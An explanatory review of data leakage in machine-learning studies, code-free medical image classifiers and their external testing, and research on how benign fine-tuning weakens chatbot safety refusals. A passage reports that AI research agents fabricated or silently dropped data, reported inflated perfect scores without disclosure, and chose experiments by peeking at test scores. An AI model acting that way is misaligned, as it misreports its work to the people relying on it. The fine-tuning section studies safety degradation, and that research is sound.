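Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which scientists had checked machine-learning studies in their own fields, and in 2023 they counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by its latest update in May 2024. Most of these errors are basic. In one review of 71 medical papers, 27 did not properly separate training data from test data. In a review of 171 legal papers, 156 had faults such as using data columns the model should not have had or training on data from after the test period.

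The total is a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The survey is not a systematic sample of papers, so it is weak evidence of how common leakage is in science as a whole. It also can't show whether trained researchers make fewer of these errors than the clinic manager would, but it does rule out the idea that leakage is mainly a beginner's mistake. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has had several such failures in his own work and expects to have more.

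Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method. All of these papers contained leakage, and after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers. A no-code tool's results screen usually shows less detail than a journal article, so a colleague who checks the manager's results screen is unlikely to spot such errors either.

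As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form that asks researchers to argue why each kind of leakage is absent from their model. Many questions would be hard for a beginner, but the clinic manager could answer the one that matters most to her, which is whether the data in each column would be available before the visit.

### AI systems that run the whole analysis

A user might hand the analysis to an AI agent to avoid these faults. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that design experiments, write the code and produce a finished paper. They invented a task, classifying rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen it in training.

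To test for leakage, the researchers gave 20 or 30 percent of the test rows the wrong label. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80 or 70 percent, and a much higher score would suggest that something was wrong. They found no case in which either system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data it was given or made up new data, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

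The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both showed selection bias. Each system chooses the most promising of several experiments, and it can see the test scores when it chooses. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. After the change, The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49 percent of trials, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory chose it in 10 percent, up from 1 percent. Both systems ran on models that are now well out of date, and newer agents may choose more carefully. The simplest fix is to hide the test scores until the choice is final, which doesn't require a better model.

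The researchers then asked a language model to find the faults. It was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74 percent when it also saw the code and the logs. Someone who asks an agent to build a model and reads only the agent's summary is in the same position as the language model that saw only the paper. The agent may have kept the code and logs, but a non-expert would need to know to ask another program or person to check them.

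Some developers build such a check into the agent. *MLE-STAR* (2025), a system that writes machine-learning programs, uses a separate checker to examine each program's data-preparation code and rewrite it if it finds leakage. The developers added this step after noticing that programs written by language models sometimes used test data while preparing the training data.

### What leakage detectors catch

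Other detectors inspect code that people have written. In 2022, Yang and colleagues built a program that traces test data through a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. It looks for three faults: training on test rows, preparing training and test rows together, and using the same test data repeatedly. The researchers checked it against 94 notebooks they had inspected by hand. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 faults.

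They then ran it on 107,603 public notebooks, and it gave at least one warning for 29.6 percent of them. The share was 33 percent for homework and 16 percent for tutorials, which beginners copy from. Many of these faults probably did little harm, since correcting a few of the notebooks often barely changed the accuracy.

The program would miss the clinic's worst errors. Its developers deliberately left out checks for target leakage and wrongly split data. Finding those errors requires understanding what the data mean, and such a program would treat the missed-visit fee like any other column of numbers.

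Machine learning has not yet solved this problem. In *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, Alturayeif and Hassine (2025) trained a model on labelled examples of code to recognise leaks. They looked for the same three faults, and their best version scored 0.72 on a 0-to-1 scale that weights missed leaks more heavily than false alarms. The test data contained only about two dozen leaks, so this figure is rough.

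Two plug-ins make Yang and colleagues' program easier to use. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) adds it to a popular code editor and suggests corrections, which its developers describe as no substitute for human judgement. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to notebooks and uses a language model to propose the corrections. Neither team remeasured how accurately the program detects leakage, and they tried the plug-ins on eight and three people respectively. A clinic manager could not use either plug-in, because a no-code tool gives her no code to check. The company that makes the tool would have to run the detector for her. Hosted platforms also have their own warnings.

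When the newer plug-in finds that someone has used the same test data repeatedly, its automatic correction inserts a placeholder where the user must load new data. Software can't supply that data, but the clinic manager could collect it by saving the model's predictions for next month's appointments, acting on none of them, and comparing them with what happened. If the clinic has 800 appointments that month, patients will miss about 55, so the share of missed visits the model catches will have a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect an overstatement of 3 points, but it would easily reveal a model that relied on the fee column and caught no missed visits.

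## Medical image classifiers built by clinicians without code

External validation means testing a model on data from a different place, time or device than its training data, such as the next month's appointments. Several teams of doctors have done this with image classifiers they built without writing code. Some models did almost as well on the new images as on their own test sets, and others did much worse.

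Other teams have published only a score from their own dataset. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built with Google's Vertex AI in August 2026. The model identifies photographs of the retina with signs of glaucoma that call for a specialist. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, often before the patient notices.

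The team took 9,540 photographs from a public dataset, half with glaucoma and half without. They uploaded the photographs with a file that labeled each one and assigned it to the training, validation or test data. The software then built the model in 1 hour and 53 minutes. On the 954 test photographs, the model correctly classified 91 percent of those with glaucoma and 94 percent of those without. The team then put the model on a live endpoint and sent it a few photographs as a demonstration. They did not use it on patients, which would also have brought legal duties.

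The test photographs came from the same dataset as the training photographs, and the split was by photograph, not by patient or eye. Bachir and colleagues state both limits. They also point out that real patients are not half ill and half healthy, and that nobody on the team checked the dataset's labels. They conclude that the model is not ready for clinical use. But the software does not show these warnings, so someone who repeated the same steps would get a working endpoint and a score of 92.5 percent without them.

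Faes and colleagues showed in 2019 that health professionals with no coding experience could build models that scored well on several kinds of medical image. The F1 scores of their five models ranged from 0.49 to 0.97, according to *Clinical performance of automated machine learning*, a systematic review of 82 studies by Thirunavukarasu, Elangovan and colleagues (2024). The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model, combines precision (the share of a model's positive calls that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds).

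A classifier's performance can depend heavily on the tool used to build it. In a 2021 comparison of no-code platforms by Korot and colleagues, F1 scores on one set of eye images ranged from 0.52 with Apple's Create ML to 0.99 with Amazon's Rekognition. A doctor who tried only one platform could easily misjudge whether the task was possible.

### Several images of one patient

Photographs of a patient's two eyes look alike, and two photographs of the same eye look even more alike. They usually share the same camera, lighting and retinal colour, and often the same diagnosis. If one photograph is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can classify the test photograph correctly by recognising the patient. The clinic's model could do the same with regular patients, and an image contains far more identifying detail than a row in a table.

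The size of the effect depends on how many test images have a companion in the training data and how much the companion helps. If a quarter of the glaucoma test photographs had one, and the model got all of those right by recognising the patient, it would need to get only 90 percent of the rest right to reach 92.5 percent overall. If half had one, it would need to get only 85 percent of the rest right. These are worst cases for each share, since the model would have classified most of the photographs with companions correctly anyway.

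Bachir and colleagues say that photographs of one person could have ended up on both sides of the glaucoma model's data split, but nobody knows whether any did.

The risk is greater with brain scans, because one MRI examination produces many slices and neighbouring slices are nearly identical. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* (Bachir, Nawathey and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, describes a model trained to distinguish five rare brain diseases. The model classified all 200 test images correctly. The public dataset had no patient identifiers, and its documentation doesn't give the number of patients.

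The team searched for identical files and removed 12 duplicates, some of which appeared in more than one of the dataset's own training, validation and test folders. This search could not find neighbouring slices or resized copies. Vertex AI then split the remaining 1,988 images at random. The team calculated with 95 percent confidence that the true accuracy was at least 98.2 percent, but this assumes the 200 images are independent. If they came from 20 patients, the result would be much less certain. Bachir and colleagues also warn about this, and say the model may have relied on technical differences between the images of each disease.

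Splitting by patient doesn't require code. Google's import file lets a builder assign each image to training or testing, so they can put all of one patient's images in the same set. Two ophthalmology trainees without coding experience did this for a model that recognises the stages of cataract surgery. They wanted to stop it from relying on clues such as the colour of a patient's iris. But the builder has to know which patient each image came from, and public datasets often leave that out.

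### When fewer patients are ill

Half the photographs in the glaucoma dataset showed signs of the disease. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, so a positive result there is more likely to be a false alarm. The table shows the expected results for a clinic that screens 10,000 people, if the model flags 91 percent of people with glaucoma and 6 percent of everyone else, as it did in its test.

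| Share of people with glaucoma | People with glaucoma flagged | Other people flagged | Positive results that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,550 | 300 | 94% |
| 10% | 910 | 540 | 63% |
| 2% | 182 | 588 | 24% |

In the last row, 200 people have glaucoma and the model detects 182 of them. It also flags 6 percent of the other 9,800, which is 588 people. So only 182 of the 770 positive results are correct. If a share *p* of people have glaucoma, the proportion of positive results that are correct is 0.91*p* / (0.91*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*)).

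A model like this could still be useful. A flagged person has a 24 percent chance of having the condition, up from 2 percent before the test, and specialists could find most of the cases by examining 770 people instead of 10,000. But a clinic that reads a positive result as a near-certain diagnosis would frighten hundreds of healthy people and might start treating some of them.

The confidence score that the endpoint returns with each prediction is misleading in the same way. If the scores are accurate for a group in which half the people have glaucoma, a score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 that a person has it. When only 2 percent of people have glaucoma, the odds before the test are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a probability of about 16 percent.

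A change in disease prevalence is the easiest form of distribution shift to correct. The clinic can redo the calculation if it knows roughly what share of its patients have the disease. It can also raise the confidence threshold above the platform's default of 0.50, which reduces false alarms but misses more cases.

A change in the mix of cases can also make a bad model look good. In *Use of Endoscopic Images in the Prediction of Submucosal Invasion*, Bang, Lim and colleagues (2021) used no-code tools to judge from images whether stomach tumours were shallow or had grown into deeper tissue. They trained one model only on shallow tumours, and it flagged anything unusual as deep. Its performance appeared to drop sharply, from 80.2 percent accuracy on the first test to 49.5 percent on images of later patients.

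The model already performed poorly on the first test. Deep tumours made up 84 percent of that test, so labelling every tumour deep would have been more accurate than the model. It recognised 91 percent of the deep tumours but only 24 percent of the shallow ones. In the second test, 61 percent of the tumours were shallow. If the model had recognised each type at the same rate as before, its accuracy would have been 49.8 percent, almost exactly what Bang and colleagues measured.

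### Other patients, instruments and phones

The glaucoma calculation assumes that the model recognises ill and healthy eyes at the same rates in the new group as in the old one. A different camera, hospital or kind of patient can change those rates, and nobody can work out by how much without testing the model on new images.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used a no-code tool to build a model that tells men's retinas from women's. The task has no medical use, but eye specialists can't do it, so the model showed that the tool could find patterns unknown to doctors. They trained it on about 174,000 photographs of volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They kept each person's photographs together when dividing the data and tested the model on volunteers photographed later.

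The model was right for 86.5 percent of those photographs, but for only 78.6 percent of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The hospital used a newer camera, and its patients were older and had more eye disease. Disease seems to explain most of the drop. The model was right for 85.4 percent of the Moorfields eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina, but for only 69.4 percent of those with disease there. If the camera had been the main problem, the model should have done badly on the healthy eyes too.

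The team also excluded about a third of the photographs from both scores because of their poor quality. Accuracy on the poor-quality Biobank photographs was 77.0 percent. A clinic that used such a model on every photograph should expect accuracy between that figure and the score on the good photographs, even with similar patients.

Touma, Antaki and Duval (2022), in *Development of a code-free machine learning model*, trained the cataract model on videos of 122 operations from one Austrian university and tested it on 10 operations from another dataset. Average precision fell from 81.0 to 54.2 percent and recall from 77.1 to 61.1 percent. The model recognised nine of the ten clips of surgeons breaking up the lens with ultrasound, but none of the ten in which they flushed and suctioned out the remains. The instrument for that step looked different in the new videos. Splitting the original data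 by patient could not have revealed this problem, because every patient in the original test had surgery with the same instruments as in the training videos.

Accuracy fell only from 96 to 93 percent, so someone who looked at nothing else would have missed the problem. Touma and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each stage of the operation, so every clip that the model correctly left out of a stage counted as a success. With ten equally common stages, a model that never recognised any of them would score 90 percent.

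The same arithmetic makes a large drop look small in a study of tomato diseases. Choudhary, Sentil and colleagues (2023) report in *Non-coding deep learning models for tomato biotic and abiotic stress classification* that accuracy fell by no more than 7 percent when they tested their models on another person's photographs. One person had taken all the training photographs with an Android phone and a magnifying lens. The new photographs also showed magnified leaves but came from an iPhone.

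| Tool | Correct labels, own test | Correct labels, new photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Teachable Machine | 91.7% | 76.3% |
| Google AutoML Vision | 96.1% | 86.6% |
| Microsoft Custom Vision | 98.2% | 88.3% |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that their models were not overfitting or leaking data, but drops of 10 to 15 points only weakly support that conclusion. When a diseased patch was too big for one picture, the photographer took several. Splitting the images individually could therefore have put pictures of the same patch in both the training and test data, as can happen with pictures of a patient's two eyes.

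The stomach study contains a more dangerous example. Bang and colleagues' best model, built with the program Neuro-T, was 92.4 percent accurate on its own test, 89.3 percent on later patients and 88.6 percent on 1,597 images from another hospital. But 84 percent of the tumours at the other hospital were shallow, so a model that called every tumour shallow would have been nearly as accurate there.

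Average recall for the two kinds of tumour was only 68.5 percent there. Together with the accuracy, this implies that the model recognised about 98 percent of the shallow tumours but only 39 percent of the deep ones, about 99 out of 253. It had found 84 percent of the deep tumours among the later patients in the first external test. Doctors can often remove a shallow tumour through the endoscope, but a deep one usually needs surgery, so mistaking a deep tumour for a shallow one could lead to the wrong operation.

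A likely reason is that only 39 percent of the deep tumours at the other hospital were advanced cancers, compared with 72 percent in the original data. Early cancers that have just begun to grow deeper are presumably harder to tell from shallow ones. The same problem could arise in glaucoma screening, where many cases would be mild. The model might then find fewer than 91 percent of cases, and the table above would be too optimistic.

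A doctor who looks at the same image might catch the model's mistakes. Bang and colleagues tested this with three doctors: an expert, a trainee and a general physician. The doctors judged 206 images alone, then with advice from a faulty model that was right half the time, and finally with advice from the best model. The faulty model did not influence the expert. It misled the trainee and the general physician somewhat, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. With the best model, the trainee improved significantly.

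Three doctors are too few to support firm conclusions, and some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images three times. The trainee improved on images they felt unsure about even when using the faulty model, whose advice was about as good as random guessing. Still, the people most likely to want a model's help are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

### Models that held up

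An ultrasound classifier from South Korea did almost as well at a new hospital as in its original test. *Use of Automated Machine Learning for Classifying Hemoperitoneum on Ultrasonographic Images* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) describes the classifier, which was designed to detect bleeding in the abdomens of injured patients. Blood often collects between the liver and the right kidney, where it appears on ultrasound as a dark area. The team trained the classifier in about a minute with Teachable Machine, a free Google website where the user drags images into two boxes and clicks a button.

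The training and internal test images came from 782 patients at three hospitals. The external test used 200 images from 82 patients at a fourth hospital.

| Test | Bleeding found | Normal images recognised | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 images from the original hospitals | 95% | 99% | 97.0% |
| 200 images from another hospital | 94% | 99% | 96.5% |

The team split the original 2,000 images at random, without keeping each patient's images together. At least 60 percent of those images must have come from patients with more than one, so many test images probably came from patients who also had images in the training data. The score barely changed at the fourth hospital, where no patients had contributed to the training data. The overlap in patients therefore probably didn't raise the first score much, unless the fourth hospital's images happened to be easier to classify.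 With 200 images in each test, the team could have missed a real drop of up to about 4 points.

The external test was easier than real use because half the images showed bleeding and the team kept only those in which the space was clearly visible. The quality of an ultrasound image depends heavily on who holds the probe, and Jeong and colleagues hope the model will help inexperienced doctors, who take the worst images. The test therefore left out poor image quality, the change most likely to cause trouble. The team acknowledges this and calls for tests on images of varying clarity.

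The even split matters less here than in the glaucoma study, because the model raised so few false alarms. If one patient in ten were bleeding, about 91 percent of the model's alarms would be correct. But that estimate depends on a single false alarm among 100 normal images, and given the study's margin of error for false alarms, the true figure could be as low as 66 percent or close to 100.

A model for classifying growths in the colon was also about as accurate on external images as on its internal test, though its scores were lower than those above. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology*, trained it on images from three hospitals to distinguish four types, from harmless growths to advanced cancer. Its accuracy was 75.3 percent on the internal test, 80.2 percent on one external set and between 73.0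 and 76.2 percent on three others. One of the four hospitals in the external test had also supplied training images. The team's earlier model, which they had programmed themselves, scored 67.3 percent on its internal test.

The two models that kept performing well were both trained on images from three hospitals. The cataract and stomach models were each trained on images from one institution, and the tomato models on photos from one person's phone. The Biobank photographs came from six centres, but were taken with the same type of camera and mostly showed healthy people. Variety in the training data may have helped, although the tasks differ too much for six cases to prove this.

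A doctor who builds a model alone will usually have images from only one clinic. That may be enough if the model is used only there, because it needs to work only on that clinic's future patients. But the clinic would have to test the model again whenever it bought a new camera or began to see a different kind of patient.

### How often anyone checks

External tests seem rare in medical AI, whether or not the builders write code. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in only 40 of 213 studies (18.8 percent). Most of those 40 used another public dataset, sometimes a different year's edition of the one used for training. *Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of models that predict diabetes risk, found that only a few studies tested their models on outside or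 future patients, and that performance sometimes fell when they did.

Thirunavukarasu and colleagues searched for clinical studies of AutoML up to July 2022 and reviewed 82, including some with tools that require code. They found much of the evidence to be at high risk of bias, partly because many studies used old, public data. None of the studies met the reporting standard for safety and errors in its results. In 28 studies, the researchers suggested that AutoML was better than conventional methods, but the published numbers supported this in only 11.

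Many no-code platforms make external testing difficult because they don't let users test a finished model on a batch of new images or export it for testing elsewhere. Jeong and colleagues had to drag their 200 external images into Teachable Machine one at a time. In the tomato study, Amazon's tool had the best average score on the original photographs, but Choudhary and colleagues left it out of the external test because it couldn't process new images until they had deployed the model. Users of such a tool have to deploy a model before they can test whether it works on images from other sources.

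Rare diseases make external tests expensive as well. If 2 percent of people have glaucoma, a clinic would have to photograph about 5,000 people, and have specialists examine them, to find 100 cases. Even then, a detection rate of 91 percent would have a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points either way. A cheaper method is to collect photographs of 100 patients known to have glaucoma and 100 people known not to have it, all taken with the clinic's own camera. The clinic could measure the model's error rates on these photographs, then use the local rate of glaucoma to calculate how many alarms would be false. The glaucoma patients would need to include mild cases, or the test would have the same weakness as the stomach model's original data.

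## Fine-tuning a safety-trained chatbot on harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as the clinic's past replies to patients, can make a chatbot more willing to help with harmful requests, such as forging a prescription. Researchers call it benign fine-tuning when the data are harmless and the builder has no wish to weaken the model's safety. (Wrong or dangerous training data can change a chatbot in other ways.)

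Most later work on the problem builds on a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. They sent the requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 being the worst. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests that got an answer scored 5.

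The training data were public collections that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. Each model went through them once.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (general instructions with answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions with answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (conversations about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

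Llama gave fully harmful answers to one of the 330 requests before training on Alpaca and about 53 afterward. The starting rates differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training, so it can't explain the increases. Safety declined unevenly across categories, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones.

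Qi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama using Meta's official recipe. They then raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and reduced the batch size, the number of examples used in each step. Both changes generally made the loss of safety worse. Training for more passes over the data did not reliably do so, probably because an overtrained model also becomes worse at answering harmful requests. They published the work in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

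### What fine-tuning rewards

Fine-tuning searches for the change in a model's weights that makes the training answers as probable as possible. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, slightly simplified, the goal is to

minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Each *i* is one training example. For the clinic, *s*ᵢ is the system prompt, *u*ᵢ is a patient's message and *a*ᵢ is the reply the clinic sent. θ is the original chatbot's weights, and Δθ is the changes that training makes to them. *p* is the probability that the changed model would write exactly that reply. The minus logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Σ adds up the penalties for all 500 replies.

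The formula contains no harmful requests or refusals. Suppose two changes to the weights make the clinic's replies equally probable, but one leaves every refusal in place and the other makes the model help with half of all forgery requests. Both have the same total penalty, so nothing in the training favours the safer one. To protect the refusals, the sum would need extra terms of the form −log *p*(*r* | *h*; θ + Δθ), where *h* is a harmful request and *r* is a refusal. The clinic's past replies probably include few or no such examples.

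The formula allows refusals to disappear but doesn't predict that they will. Training starts from the original weights and changes them in small steps, so the model usually keeps much of what it could do before. The formula therefore doesn't explain why refusals are often lost.

### How much newer models lose

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models. For most of them they used LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples, and they repeated it three times with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

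The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Model | Original | After Alpaca | After GSM8K | After MedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 25–26% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 64–68% | 22–25% | 23–28% |
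| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 19–29% | 24–36% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 16–24% | 0.7–1.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 17–22% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.3–2.8% |

The kind of data made the biggest difference. Alpaca weakened refusals in every run, and Dolly and a collection of programming instructions did so in most runs. The maths and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, but the maths problems made OLMo-2-13B comply with about a quarter to a third of harmful requests. The clinic's letters are free-form replies to all sorts of messages, so they are probably more like Alpaca than like the maths and medical questions, but that is a guess.

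Results also varied by chance. Three runs of Qwen3-14B on the same programming data ended with compliance rates of 10, 13 and 36 percent. A builder who fine-tunes the same model twice on the same data could therefore get one version that is much less safe than the other. For the same reason, the gap between Alpaca and Dolly in the 2023 results might be partly due to chance.

Fine-tuning all the weights damaged safety more than using LoRA. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca, compliance with harmful requests reached 74 to 83 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 44 to 53 percent for Qwen3-8B. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods with different amounts of Alpaca data. They measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

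| Model and method | Unsafe answers: original, 100 examples, 5,000 examples | MMLU score: original, 100 examples, 5,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2%, 75.4%, 71.2% | 68.6%, 55.0%, 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4%, 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3%, 4.5%, 9.1% | 74.3%, 74.2%, 71.7% |

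Guo and colleagues emphasise that just 100 harmless examples can destroy a model's refusals while its general ability declines much less. That description fits Qwen2.5 better than Llama. After 100 examples, Llama had lost almost a third of its lead over guessing on MMLU, and after 5,000 it barely beat guessing. A builder would probably notice that such a model was broken. The LoRA version of Llama trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because it kept nearly all of its general knowledge but answered 45 percent of harmful requests unsafely.

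### Experiments with little or no loss

Some recent experiments found almost no loss of safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. One was Llama-3.1-8B, which had stopped refusing many harmful requests in the other two studies. Its average harm score on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from about 1.01 before fine-tuning to 1.13 after, on a scale from 1 to 5.

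The scoring method is unlikely to explain this disagreement. An average of 1.13 means that at most 13 percent of the answers scored above 1, whereas Cao and colleagues, who took most of their harmful requests from AdvBench, found compliance rates of 34 to 59 percent. Data cleaning and training settings are more plausible reasons, but nobody seems to have tested them one at a time.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose training settings as a practitioner might, by looking for the best task performance. They trained four small models with LoRA and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that did best at maths solved 68 percent of problems, up from 46 percent, while its share of harmful answers rose only from 5.1 to 6.9 percent. Maths training reduced Qwen3-4B's share of harmful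 answers from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, and the researchers could not explain why.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, found weakened safety in large developers' finished models for mathematics and programming, but not in a medical one. Different companies made these models and may have given them different amounts of safety training, so the comparison can't show that medical data are safer.

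Of the fine-tuning settings, the learning rate has the most consistent evidence linking it to a loss of safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness rose as the learning rate went above 0.00005 and then levelled off. That study used harmless examples chosen because they were likely to weaken safety, but Qi and colleagues saw the same tendency with ordinary Alpaca data. A no-code tool that hides the learning rate could therefore make its users safer or less safe, depending on the default.

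### Why harmless data weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes but didn't test them. The model might forget its safety training, or being helpful might conflict with refusing.

Losing the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones explains little of why fine-tuned models become less safe. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a request is harmful. They fitted the probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. Using the activity at the last word of each request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92 percent of the harmful requests.

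The probes detected a change slightly later, at the final marker before the answer begins, where the separation shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87 percent in models that still refused. Among fine-tuned versions of the same model, those that had lost more refusals generally showed more shrinkage.

The near-perfect results come partly from the test material, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may have differed in style. On requests from other collections, the weakened models kept a median of 84 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. A probe also can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. But if the weakened models had lost this distinction, the results should have been much worse on both sets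 of requests.

The location of the change supports the idea that safety training mainly governs the first few words of an answer. A chatbot writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each depends on those before it. An answer that begins "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, while one that begins with the first item of a list usually continues as help. Every example in Alpaca trains the model to start answering, which could carry over to harmful requests. When Cao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B how to rob a bank, the original model refused. It began a numbered plan after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the same number of maths problems.

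When Guo and colleagues made one weakened model, a version of Llama with extra safety training, begin its answers with "I'm sorry", unsafe answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. They conclude that the model had retained its knowledge of what to refuse. Their evidence is mixed, though, because almost any text that begins with an apology is likely to continue as a refusal, even without special knowledge of safety.

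In another test, the researchers copied the internal state after the safe model's final layer into the weakened model, just before the first word. This restored 97 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing, which was nearly inevitable because the final state almost completely determines the next word. Their finding that ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero is more informative, though a model that refused everything would also give no unsafe answers.

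### Learning to answer instead of refusing

Wang, Hu and colleagues turned the idea of a tension between helping and refusing into a more precise explanation, which they call safety offset learning. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the wording sounds dangerous. Fine-tuning on such requests paired with helpful answers teaches the model to answer them, and it may then start answering harmful requests too. A clinic could accidentally include such examples in its training data, such as a patient's question about how many painkillers are too many and a nurse's sensible reply.

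To test the explanation, the researchers took 100 harmless examples and reworded the instructions in four ways, keeping the answers the same. The versions differed in how often Llama-3.1-8B refused them before training.

| Harmless instructions refused before training | Average harm score after training (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- |
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the original wording gave a score of 1.00. The answers and the number of examples stayed the same, so the wording of the instructions must have caused the difference, although the team ran each version only once.

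Training on harmless instructions that the original model refused did not always weaken its safety much. In another experiment, the team inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions. When four keywords always appeared at the end, the original model refused 94 percent of the instructions, but after training on them it failed to refuse only 5 percent of harmful requests. When the same keywords were scattered through the text, the original model refused 91 percent of the instructions, and after training it failed to refuse 69 percent of harmful requests. The researchers think the model can learn to ignore keywords in a fixed position, but when they are scattered it learns to refuse less in general.

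A similar shortcut might explain why fine-tuning on maths problems usually does little damage. The problems all look alike, so a model can learn to answer them without changing how it responds to other requests. But nobody has shown this, and OLMo-2-13B is a clear exception to the pattern.

Safety offset learning probably doesn't explain most of the loss of safety from fine-tuning on ordinary Alpaca data. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3 percent of a sample of cleaned Alpaca instructions before fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed their reworded examples with ordinary ones, most of the damage appeared only once the reworded examples made up more than 70 percent of the data.

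### Which examples do the damage

Another explanation is that some harmless examples resemble harmful ones inside the model, so both change the weights in similar ways. Guo and colleagues tested whether safety declines only when the examples have this resemblance. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights matched that of harmful data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 with the weakest match. Unsafe answers rose to 53 percent, compared with 76 percent after training on 100 random examples. Avoiding the riskiest examples reduced the loss of safety, but most of it remained. With a second ranking method, the supposedly safer examples made one of the three versions of the model slightly less safe than random examples did.

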